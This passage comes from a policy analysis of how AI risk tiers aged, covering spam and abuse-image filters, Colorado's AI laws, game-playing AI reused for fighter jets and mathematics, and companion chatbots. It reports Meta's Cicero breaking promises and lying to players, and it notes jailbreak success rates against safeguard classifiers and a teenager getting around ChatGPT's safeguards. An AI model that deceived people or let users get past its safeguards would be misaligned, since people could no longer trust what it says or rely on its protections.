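| Cut-off at 95% | 0.05% | 2.5 million | 1% | 50 million |
| Cut-off at 50% | 0.2% | 10 million | 0.1% | 5 million |

Even with the higher cut-off, which handles 99.95% of legitimate mail correctly, the service loses more than 900 million real messages a year. With the same software, an office that receives 5,000 legitimate messages a day would lose two or three of them. The average also doesn't show whose messages are lost. Losing one message in 2,000 is a nuisance if the losses are random, but it could ruin a business that sent most of the lost messages.

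### Campaign email

In the 2020 US election, several candidates complained that email services were hiding their messages from supporters. Iqbal, Khan and colleagues tested this in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022). They opened 102 accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, signed them up for emails from both main presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates, and collected 318,108 messages between July and November 2020.

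The researchers left 66 of the accounts untouched to see what the filters did without user input. In these accounts, Gmail marked 67.6% of emails from right-wing candidates as spam, compared with 8.2% from left-wing candidates. Outlook marked 95.8% of left-wing emails and 75.4% of right-wing emails as spam. Yahoo also marked more left-wing emails as spam.

These differences don't show that anyone designed a filter to favour a party. Campaigns differ in how often they write, which mailing companies they use and how many recipients complain. Gmail marked a larger share of each side's emails as spam in weeks when that side sent more, which suggests volume played some part. The study also counted any blocked campaign email against the filter, because the accounts had subscribed. But Google defines spam as whatever the user doesn't want, and people often stop wanting emails they signed up for.

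Google replied that Gmail adjusts to how each user handles their messages. Muhammad Shahzad, one of the researchers, partly agreed. He told the Washington Post in May 2022 that the bias in Gmail almost disappeared once the team started using the accounts as a person would, although the biases in Outlook and Yahoo did not. The headline numbers therefore apply better to new accounts than to a typical voter's inbox.

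The Republican National Committee complained to the Federal Election Commission, which dismissed the case in January 2023. The committee also sued Google in October 2022, but a federal judge dismissed the suit in 2023 and an amended version in 2024. Google ran a pilot programme that let registered campaigns bypass its spam filter, but ended it in early 2023. In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission warned Google's parent company that partisan filtering might break consumer protection law.

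In *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, Barrabi (2026) reported on a newer study by Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, who tried to estimate how much money the errors cost. They examined two periods in 2025 when filters were catching emails from WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform. First-time donations fell 83% below normal on Outlook in the spring and 75% below normal across the three email services in the summer. The summer drop ended in mid-September, when Google stopped using an outside blacklist that had wrongly flagged emails.

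Ellis and Powell estimated that Republicans missed 142,126 first-time donations worth $117 million, or about $820 each. That seems high for a first online donation, so I trust the fall in donations more than the dollar figure.

 The Outlook result is also awkward for any simple story of bias, because in 2020 Outlook had been harder on the left.

Google has brought back a way around the filter. Since 8 September 2026, less than two months before the midterm elections, its Verified Sender Program has let qualifying political committees avoid Gmail's usual spam filtering. To qualify, committees must pass identity and security checks and keep their spam rate below 0.3% (Horne, 2026, *Gmail is making it harder to ignore political fundraising emails*). Greenwood (2026), in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*, noted that Google announced the change quietly, in a post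 on its help pages.

These filters became consequential mainly because their reach grew. A few companies came to handle most personal email, and campaigns came to depend on email for small donations. The filters' purpose did not change, and there is no sign that a jump in capability caused the dispute. Researchers also measured the errors for the first time. Iqbal and colleagues knew of no earlier published work on political bias in spam filters, so an official who called the filters minimal-risk before 2022 had little evidence to the contrary. The Commission, however, used them as an example of minimal risk after the study came out.

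### Closed accounts

Filters that detect images of child sexual abuse have changed more. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, introduced in 2009, compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so it rarely flags a new family photo. In 2018 Google released a classifier that estimates whether an uncatalogued image shows abuse. The classifier can find victims the older method would miss, but it also has to account for context.

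In August 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times on a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google flagged the images, closed his account and reported him. He lost his email, contacts, photos and phone number. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google refused to restore the account. Hill found a second father, in Houston, with a very similar story.

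Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate. Google closed more than 270,000 accounts over such material in 2021, and nobody outside the company knows how many were closed by mistake. Figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties in 2022 allow a partial check. Of the 4,192 reports that reached Irish police through the US clearing house in 2020, about 20% contained actual abuse material and about 11% were false alarms. Those reports came from many companies, and some did not start with a classifier.

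False alarms are especially hard to avoid when the target is rare. If one photo in 100,000 were illegal, a classifier that wrongly flagged one innocent photo in 10,000 would produce about ten false alarms for every illegal image it found. Human reviewers can remove many of these false alarms, but the Google reviewer who looked at the San Francisco father's photos did not catch the mistake.

In this case, the software's capability changed from recognising known images to judging new ones. False alarms also became more harmful as people came to keep their email, photos and phone service in one account. Few people would argue that companies should stop looking for abuse images, and a miss can leave a child in danger. There is a better case for changing how companies handle false alarms, because an effective appeal would have spared this father most of the harm without letting any abuse images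 through.

### Deleted evidence and lawful speech

In 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos. Within months, groups documenting the war in Syria reported that their videos and whole channels had disappeared. The software was designed to detect violent footage with extremist symbols, and evidence of an extremist group's crimes has the same features. YouTube restored some of the material after complaints.

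Such footage can serve as evidence in court. In August 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, relying heavily on videos of killings that had circulated on social media. Human Rights Watch, in *Video Unavailable* (2020), checked 5,396 pieces of online content that its reports had cited and found that 619, or 11%, were gone. A dead link doesn't show whether software, a moderator or the uploader removed the post, so the share that filters deleted is unknown. When software blocks a video before anyone sees it, investigators may never learn that it existed.

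YouTube could now remove videos faster than people could copy them, and prosecutors had started to use the platform as an archive, though nobody had designed it for that.

Errors also vary by language and dialect. BSR, the consultancy that had assessed Facebook's role in Myanmar, reviewed Meta's moderation during the May 2021 violence in Israel and Gaza. Its 2022 report found that Meta had removed too much Arabic content and too little Hebrew content, partly because it had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that hate-speech classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American.

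In these cases, the filters changed mostly in how widely they were used. A company can extend a filter to a new country much faster than it can collect good examples of how people there speak, and if the filter does badly in a language with few speakers, its overall accuracy will barely change.

### Filters as safeguards on advanced models

Developers of general-purpose models now use filters to stop their systems from helping with serious crimes. One classifier may check what the user asks and another what the model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports a test of such filters. Attempts to get forbidden help from a model succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% with them, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. That increase is small, but it would mean 3.8 million extra refusals per billion requests.

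Missing a dangerous request is worse than flagging a harmless one, the reverse of email filtering. A spam filter that misses a message wastes a few seconds, whereas a filter that misses a request for help with a biological weapon could contribute to many deaths. Developers therefore have reason to set a low cut-off and accept more false alarms, which mainly affect people with legitimate reasons to ask, such as biologists and security engineers.

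Anthropic's current models show one way to handle this. The company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Separate access rules reduce the conflict created by a single cut-off, which would either block too many of these researchers or let through too many requests from strangers.

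This arrangement makes it hard to rate the model and its filter separately. Fable's general release depends on its safeguards, so it is at best what Black and Baldwin call a net low risk. The filter still sorts text, as filters always have, but a miss can now do more harm because the system behind it is more capable.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado tried to word its 2024 AI Act to deal with changing uses. The Act classified a system as high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". This meant a decision that significantly affected someone's access to, or the cost or terms of, one of eight things, including jobs, housing, health care and insurance. Companies that built or used high-risk systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and those that used them would also have had to assess the systems' impact every year.

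Lawmakers also listed technologies that were not high-risk "unless" they made or substantially influenced such a decision. An early version, *Colorado 2024 SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), listed spam filtering, calculators and spell-checkers. The *Senate Floor Amendment* (Colorado General Assembly) added AI-enabled video games and some chatbots, and defined a substantial factor as AI output that assists in a consequential decision and can alter the outcome. The software trade group BSA (2024) later proposed edits to the enacted law, and its copy of the law contains the same "unless" condition.

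Governor Jared Polis signed the Act on 17 May 2024 with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it, Workforce Bulletin reported. Its start date slipped from February to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the Act was unconstitutionally vague and violated free speech, and the US Department of Justice joined the suit on xAI's side, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, so the original Act never took effect.

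The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the high-risk label. It covers automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning the output must be more than a trivial factor and must actually affect the outcome. ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026) notes that under the older test, it was enough that the output could affect the outcome. The new law also removes the annual impact assessments and the specific duty to prevent discrimination. Companies must instead tell people when they use such technology, explain adverse decisions within 30 days, and let people correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, get a human review.

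| Technology | 2024 Act (never in force) | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filtering | Exempt unless a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Exempt without that condition |
| Content moderation | Not on the list of exemptions | Excluded from "consequential decision" |
| AI-enabled video games | Exempt unless a substantial factor in a consequential decision | No longer listed, so the general test applies |
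| General-purpose chatbots | Exempt on the same condition, if a policy banned harmful or discriminatory content | Exempt if not intended for consequential decisions and a policy forbids that use |

On content moderation, Colorado went the opposite way from Canada's lapsed proposal to list it as high-impact.

The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date in late November. The attorney general must first finish the detailed rules. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), leaves the exemptions to the statute. Crenshaw (2026) responded to a revised October draft for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Crenshaw asked the department to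 narrow a presumption about when technology materially influences a decision and to allow at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties.

The xAI case could delay enforcement further. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) quotes a court order that shields companies from enforcement over anything they do until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The law firm said the request was due by 11 June, whereas Chambers said it was due after the rulemaking.

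### Does a conditional exemption follow use?

Suppose an employer's spam filter starts sending some job applications to a junk folder that recruiters never check. Under the 2024 wording, the filter would arguably have been a substantial factor in deciding who got an interview. It would then have become high-risk without any lawmaker or regulator amending a list. The 2026 law exempts spam filtering by name. A company that marketed its applicant-rejection software as a "spam filter" might still lose in court, but it would have an argument that was not available under the older law.

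The 2024 condition largely repeated the general definition of a high-risk system. Under that definition, a system was high-risk only if it made or substantially influenced a consequential decision, and the listed technologies were exempt unless they did the same. The list therefore changed nothing for spam filters, although it may have reassured companies that sold them. The general definition already tied a system's classification to its use, and the exemption did not interfere with that.

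There is a reasonable case for the unconditional exemption. Almost every business has a spam filter, very few decide anything important, and a firm rule saves companies from analysing their email systems. The older test was also broad, since many tools can alter a decision. But lawmakers had already narrowed the test in 2026, and they could have kept spam filtering subject to the narrower version, since they kept conditions for chatbots and spreadsheets.

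Even the 2024 design would have missed most of the harm from filters. Campaign email, closed accounts and war footage fall outside its eight areas, and its definition of high risk did not depend on how many people were affected. The design also relied on companies to notice when a system's use had changed. The Act required yearly reviews only for high-risk systems, so an employer that believed its spam filter was exempt would have had no duty to check which emails the filter sent to junk.

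## Did game-playing AI stay harmless?

The European Commission has used AI-enabled video games as an example of minimal risk since it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. "AI in games" can mean a program that plays a game (such as a chess engine), the method used to train it, or a character that talks to players through a language model. Chess engines are as harmless as ever. But engineers have used the training method to build software that flies fighter jets, and talking characters have brought the problems of chatbots into games that children play.

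### How a program learns by playing itself

In reinforcement learning, a program tries an action, receives a reward or penalty, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned rewards. In self-play, its opponents are copies of itself, so it needs no human teacher and its opponents improve as it does. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe a version built at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory:

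1. The newest version of the program plays many games against a library of its older versions, meeting the stronger ones more often.
2. The system checks the newest version's win rate at intervals.
3. When the win rate is high enough, a frozen copy joins the library and training continues.

The older versions keep the program from learning tricks that work against only one opponent.

Search is looking ahead before choosing a move. AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, combined search with self-play. A neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win from a given position. The search then tries out lines of play, each time following the move with the highest priority:

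priority = average result of the move so far + a bonus for promising moves that the search has rarely tried

The program usually plays the move it explored most. Afterwards, the network learns to predict both the search's choices and the winner, which improves the next search.

AlphaZero's design worked for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), but the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. Engineers can apply the design to other problems only if they can simulate those problems and score the results.

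### A poker program and an army contract

Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown developed the poker program Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University. In January 2017 it beat four professionals by a combined $1,766,250 in chips, according to the university's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

Libratus prepared by playing against itself. At each decision, it kept a running total, called regret, of how much better each option would have done than its actual play. It then chose among the options in proportion to their positive regret. For example, if calling had a regret of 6, folding 2 and raising −3, the program would call 75% of the time, fold 25% of the time and never raise. Over many hands, its average strategy became very hard to exploit.

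This procedure is not specific to cards. Sandholm described the algorithms as "game-independent" in an interview published by Fortune (2017), and the university's announcement listed military strategy and cybersecurity as possible uses. Sandholm founded a company, Strategy Robot, in 2018. That August it received a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million, according to a WIRED article quoted by Slashdot. Sandholm would not discuss specific projects but said the technology could handle simulations involving decisions such as where to place military units. The contract shows that the military wanted the method, but there is no public evidence that its use changed a military decision.

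Carnegie Mellon developed a later poker program, Pluribus, with Facebook. Quartz quoted an assurance that the program's "poker-specific code" would not have defence applications. That assurance covered only the code for one game, while Strategy Robot was selling military applications of the same laboratory's research.

### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest in which eight teams' AI agents flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other. DeMay and colleagues, who helped run it, cited earlier successes in Go and the video game StarCraft II as reasons to use reinforcement learning.

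The organisers had turned air combat into a game with a score. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the rule. An aircraft did damage while its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of its nose:

damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) ÷ 2,500

The rate is one unit per second at 500 feet and half a unit per second at 1,750 feet. An untrained agent would almost never reach this position by chance, so Pope and colleagues used expert knowledge to design extra rewards for intermediate steps. Their Lockheed Martin agent came second.

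The winning agent, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The pilot wore a virtual reality headset. The agent had what DeMay and colleagues call "perfect state information", meaning it always received its opponent's exact position, while real pilots rely on imperfect sensors.

Later flights removed some of these advantages:

- In April 2024, DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced the first dogfighting tests in the air between an AI-flown F-16, the modified X-62A, and one flown by a human.
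- The next month, an AI-controlled F-16 carried the US Air Force secretary at more than 550 miles an hour while pursuing a crewed jet, as reported by Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*.
- In July 2026, DARPA (2026) reported that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can take control with a switch.
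- In August 2026, Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, reported that the X-62A had used infrared sensor data to guide itself into position against another jet.

In September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights by AI as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step. The Swedish manufacturer Saab had already tested AI in combat beyond visual range in 2025, when its Gripen E fighter flew with Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing. Centaur was trained by reinforcement learning, according to GovConExec. In November 2026, Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported that Saab had also flown its own agents, trained over millions of simulated flight hours.

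These were all trials, and some other military systems have a weaker link to games. *US Air Force's 650 MPH Autonomous Fighter Jet Fires Live Missiles* (Greenbaum, 2026) reports that an autonomous US drone recently fired live missiles for the first time. That test alone doesn't show that a method from games has reached a weapon, because engineers can also build autonomy from hand-written rules.

The dogfights had a broader purpose. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the US Air Force's test pilot school, said in an article from Edwards Air Force Base that the lessons from them apply to "every task you could give to an autonomous system".

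### From AlphaZero to mathematics and code

DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, adapted AlphaZero for a more peaceful use. In 2022 its AlphaTensor system searched for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) by treating the problem as a single-player game. DeepMind engineer Thomas Hubert told VentureBeat that it was "the same algorithm that learned how to play chess", extended to handle far more possible moves.

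AlphaDev did the same for sorting, the routine task of putting data in order. Each move added one low-level computer instruction, and AlphaDev earned rewards for correct results and speed (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*). The new algorithms were up to 70% faster on short sequences but only about 1.7% faster on sequences of more than 250,000 items. They are now in a standard library for the programming language C++, which millions of developers use.

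Google DeepMind (2024) then combined AlphaZero's algorithm with a language model to create AlphaProof, which learned to write proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof scored 28 of 42 points on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which is silver-medal level.

A successor, AlphaProof Nexus, moved on to research problems. Google DeepMind presented the results in May 2026 and published them in *Science* that October (Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus, 2026, *KI in der Mathematik*). The system tried 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine. It also solved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. However, *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题* (张, 2026) reports that a basic version, which relied mainly on a commercial language model and Lean, solved the same nine Erdős problems,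 although it needed more computing power for the harder ones. The specialised method inherited from games saved computing power on those problems but was not needed to solve them, so a regulator who tracked only AlphaZero's descendants would have missed another way to build a system with the same ability.

### Did Cicero deceive its opponents?

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, make promises and often break them. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program and played online against people who mostly didn't know it was a machine. Meta said it had trained Cicero to be largely honest.

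*AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Peter Park and colleagues, disputes the view that game-playing AI stayed harmless. In one of its examples, Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI, made a commitment it never intended to keep. In another, Cicero was playing Austria and attacked Russia after agreeing not to. When a player asked Cicero where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

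These examples differ in strength. Cicero based its messages on the moves it was planning at the time, but it made a new plan each turn, so a promise could be honest when sent and broken later. That could explain the attack on Russia, but not a commitment that conflicted with the plan from the start. The claim about a girlfriend was plainly false, though it may have come from a language model imitating human players' excuses, with no strategy behind it.

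*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) tested Cicero in new games and asked the human players to mark which messages were lies. It concluded that Cicero won mainly through strategy and was limited in its ability to persuade and deceive. So even if Cicero lied, that may not be why it won.

Bluffing is part of Diplomacy, so a broken alliance harms nobody outside the game. It is more worrying that Cicero's developers tried to make it honest and did not fully succeed. Meta told reporters in 2024 that Cicero was purely a research project and that the company had no plans to use the work in its products. That is a good defence of the application, but it doesn't settle whether the same training problem could appear in other systems.

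### Characters that talk to players

Older game characters speak lines a writer has approved, whereas a character connected to a language model can answer almost anything. In May 2025 Epic Games added an AI-voiced Darth Vader to Fortnite, a game popular with children and teenagers. Players soon got him to swear, and Epic changed the software within the hour. The intended purpose was still entertainment, but nobody could review all the dialogue in advance.

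EU law regulates such characters by what they do. National Law Review's *Some Implications of the EU AI Act on Video Game Developers* (2025) goes through the tiers, and several can apply within one game:

| System in or derived from a game | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Computer opponent in an offline chess game | No specific duties |
| Character that chats through a language model | Players must know that it is AI, unless this is obvious |
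| Character that infers emotions from a player's face or voice | High-risk, with the main duties starting in December 2027 |
| Character that manipulates players into spending, causing significant harm | Banned |
| AI agent made only for military aircraft | Outside the Act |

The emotion rule applies only to systems that use biometric data, so a character that guesses a player's mood from typed words would normally avoid the high-risk tier. The ban on manipulation requires significant harm, and ordinary sales pressure does not meet that threshold. The Act separately bans exploiting age-related vulnerabilities when this causes significant harm, which gives children some extra protection.

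The Act treats toys differently because its Annex I list includes toy safety law. A talking toy can be high-risk when that law requires an outside check. In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG reported that a talking teddy bear called Kumma had discussed sexual fetishes with testers and explained how to light matches. The same conversation with a character on a screen would not lead to a product check.

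US federal privacy law requires online services directed at children under 13 to get parental consent before collecting most personal information, including voice recordings. It regulates data more than conversation. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, exempts video game characters conditionally, as Colorado's original exemption for video games did. The character must keep to the game and be unable to discuss self-harm, mental health or sexually explicit conduct. A character that chats freely loses the exemption, but the law applies to it only if it also meets the general definition of a companion, which includes being able to sustain a relationship with the user.

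### Was the minimal-risk label wrong?

The chess opponent was correctly classified as minimal risk, and applying the AI Act's criteria today would give the same result. The Act already distinguishes between chess opponents and talking characters, which are subject to quite different duties, but "AI-enabled video games" is now a misleading example because it covers both.

The military cases are not examples of out-of-date classifications either, because the Act excludes systems made or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever their risk. It does so partly because national security remains the responsibility of member states. Legislators knew about military AI and left it to other rules. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, for instance, requires senior officials to review many such systems before development and again before use.

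The method's spread also differs from function creep, in which an existing system gradually takes on new tasks. Engineers built and trained new agents for the F-16 using related techniques, so a regulator could not have addressed the change by moving an existing game program to a higher risk tier.

A list of applications works when someone can name a use and the people it affects. For example, it can cover software that ranks job applicants, whether that software relies on reinforcement learning or a hand-written formula. But the list doesn't show when a method developed for a harmless use has become good enough for a dangerous one, and it can't assign duties to uses outside the law's scope. It can also miss what a method produces. The sorting routines discovered by the AI system AlphaDev are now ordinary computer code, which would not count as AI under the Act.

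Rating methods instead of applications would create a worse problem, because a high-risk label for self-play would put duties on hobbyists' chess programs and miss a dogfighting agent made from hand-written rules. Watching for transfers between fields would be more practical, and some of these were public early. Carnegie Mellon named military strategy as a use for Libratus in 2017, about a year before Sandholm founded Strategy Robot. DARPA broadcast its simulated dogfights on YouTube more than three years before it announced that an AI had flown against a human pilot in the air.

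## How did chatbots and image generators move up from labelling duties?

Chatbots and image generators have mostly stayed under labelling duties. A company that offers an ordinary chatbot in the EU still has the main duty that the European Commission proposed in April 2021, to tell people they are talking to a machine. But EU legislators later wrote separate rules for the large models behind chatbots, and in 2026 they banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent. Companion chatbots, which some users treat as friends or partners, have stayed in the same EU tier, but several US states have passed laws specifically for them.

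### The 2021 proposal

The European Commission's 2021 proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)*, included transparency rules for systems that interact with people or that generate or manipulate content. Anyone using AI to make a deepfake (a realistic fake image, recording or video) would have to disclose that it was artificial, with some exceptions. eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act* describes chatbots as a limited risk with "minimum transparency obligations". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission proposes first ever legal framework to regulate AI* quotes the Commission's reason, that users could then "take an informed decision to continue or step back". The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models.

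*A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mazzini, 2021), a Commission official's presentation from that month, gave "impersonation" by bots as the example of transparency risk, which suggests the harm the Commission had in mind. If the danger is that someone mistakes a machine for a person, a label mostly solves it. A label does much less for a lonely teenager who knows the character is software and grows dependent on it anyway. It also doesn't help the subject of a fake nude, who is humiliated even if everyone knows the picture is fake.

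The proposal also classified police software for detecting deepfakes as high-risk, while requiring only disclosure for software that makes them. Legislators later removed this detection software from the high-risk list.

### ChatGPT and the chapter on general-purpose models

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users about two months later. ChatGPT was hard to place in a scheme that classifies AI by intended purpose, because the same product could write a poem, sort CVs or respond to someone's troubles.

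EU governments had noticed part of this problem earlier. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the negotiations between member states, drafted an article on general-purpose systems that would have left most of them outside the rules. The governments' joint position of 6 December 2022 went further and would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could be used in high-risk ways, once the Commission had worked out the details. ChatGPT did not prompt this change, because the text was largely settled before ChatGPT came out.

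ChatGPT's influence is easier to see in the European Parliament, which voted in June 2023 for direct duties on "foundation models" and extra duties for generative AI. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The political agreement in December 2023 kept the rules binding, and they became Chapter V of the AI Act.

Under that chapter, providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models, identified mainly by the computing power used in training, must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The duties began on 2 August 2025, two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. Legislators could move this quickly because they were already considering a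 bill, whereas a new law would have had to start with a Commission proposal.

The chapter regulates models regardless of how they are used, so it did not move chatbots to a higher risk tier. A small company that builds a companion app on somebody else's model still mainly has to disclose that the companion is AI. The chapter also left model providers a lot of discretion over sexual images, as Heinz and Batista Cabanas (2026) explain in *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’*.

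### Deaths linked to chatbots

In March 2023, while Parliament was still preparing its position, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had died by suicide after six weeks of confiding in a chatbot called Eliza. His widow believed he would still be alive without those conversations. Legislators could have known about this kind of risk before they finished the Act, although one widow's account is weak evidence for a new high-risk category.

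Two later American cases became better known. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on the app Character.AI. His mother sued that October, alleging that the company had designed a product that made children dependent and had failed to protect them. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle the case and several similar suits.

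Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had got around its safeguards, in breach of its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Nobody disputes the deaths or the long conversations, and the families have published some of what the chatbots wrote. It is much harder to establish that a chatbot caused a death, because people may use chatbots more as their distress gets worse. The Florida case was settled, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused that death.

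### How many people use chatbots this way

In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers, the US non-profit Common Sense Media found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. However, companionship is a small part of how people use general chatbots. In a study of ChatGPT use published that September, OpenAI and its academic co-authors classified 1.9% of messages as relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% as games and role-play.

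In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate shows how many people a bad response could reach, which the EU's disclosure tier doesn't take into account. It doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse, since many people have suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot.

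Experiments have had mixed results. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. Researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, on 210 adults who had a mental health condition or were at risk of one. Among depressed participants who used it, symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average, a much bigger improvement than among those on the waiting list. Staff monitored Therabot's messages, a safeguard that ordinary companion apps don't offer, but the result is a reason to avoid rules so strict that nobody builds such a tool.

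### American laws on companions

US states acted sooner than the EU, and they did it by defining new categories of chatbot:

| State law | In force | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, mental health chatbots | May 2025 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI; don't sell users' health information; limits on advertising |
| Illinois, AI therapy | August 2025 | No therapy by AI; licensed professionals may use AI for support tasks |
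| New York, AI companions | November 2025 | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services; remind users regularly that the companion isn't human |
| California, companion chatbots | January 2026 | Publish and follow a protocol on suicidal thoughts; remind known minors to take breaks; keep sexually explicit images from them |

California's definition of a companion chatbot is especially relevant to outdated risk tiers because it depends partly on what a chatbot can do. It covers a chatbot that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. If a company gave a general assistant a long memory and a warmer personality, the assistant could legally become a companion chatbot even if the company still advertised it as a work tool. The definition's scope is uncertain, however,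 because almost any good general chatbot could arguably meet it already.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they measure and limit harm to children from companion chatbots. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. Bereaved parents testified to a Senate subcommittee the same month, and in October two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. In November, an advisory committee of the Food and Drug Administration discussed how to regulate mental health devices that use generative AI.

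### Why the Commission chose to keep watching

One EU member state asked the European Commission whether self-help chatbots that are not medical devices should be high-risk, and several organisations raised companion chatbots in a public consultation. The Commission answered in its first annual review of the Act's lists, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, published on 20 May 2026.

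The Commission reasoned that other rules already covered the worst cases. A chatbot sold as a treatment for a mental illness would probably be a medical device, which is subject to strict controls. One that manipulates users or exploits their vulnerabilities in a harmful way might be illegal under the AI Act's bans. A companion chatbot that uses emotion recognition can be high-risk. Most of the rest don't fit any use listed in Annex III. For these, the Commission expected disclosure duties, along with the DSA and data protection law where they apply, to reduce some of the risk. It decided to monitor these chatbots closely and collect more evidence before considering any change.

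Critics can reply that the absence of a listed use shows nothing about how dangerous the chatbots are. The Commission can add uses only within Annex III's eight existing areas, and emotional support is not obviously in any of them. It doesn't have to review the areas themselves until August 2028. So even with strong evidence of harm, the Commission might not be able to classify most companion chatbots as high-risk on its own authority.

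Disclosure is also a weak remedy for dependence. Character.AI already told users that everything its characters said was made up. The emotion recognition rule does not cover text-only companions or text-only game characters.

The Commission's evidence was also old. It analysed incidents reported up to 31 May 2025, and its consultation closed that July, before the Raine family sued and the American inquiries began. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents consent. The Commission's reply (European Parliament, 2026) points to guidelines on protecting minors online, which include safeguards for some AI features. Those guidelines are for online platforms, and a chatbot used only for private conversations may not be one.

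There is still a reasonable case for waiting. The causal evidence is weak, and some chatbots probably help people. The main high-risk duties for listed uses also don't start until December 2027, so an earlier listing would have protected nobody before then. Waiting is harder to defend if the Commission would need new legislation to act on what it learns, because that would add years to the delay.

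### From labels to a ban on "nudification"

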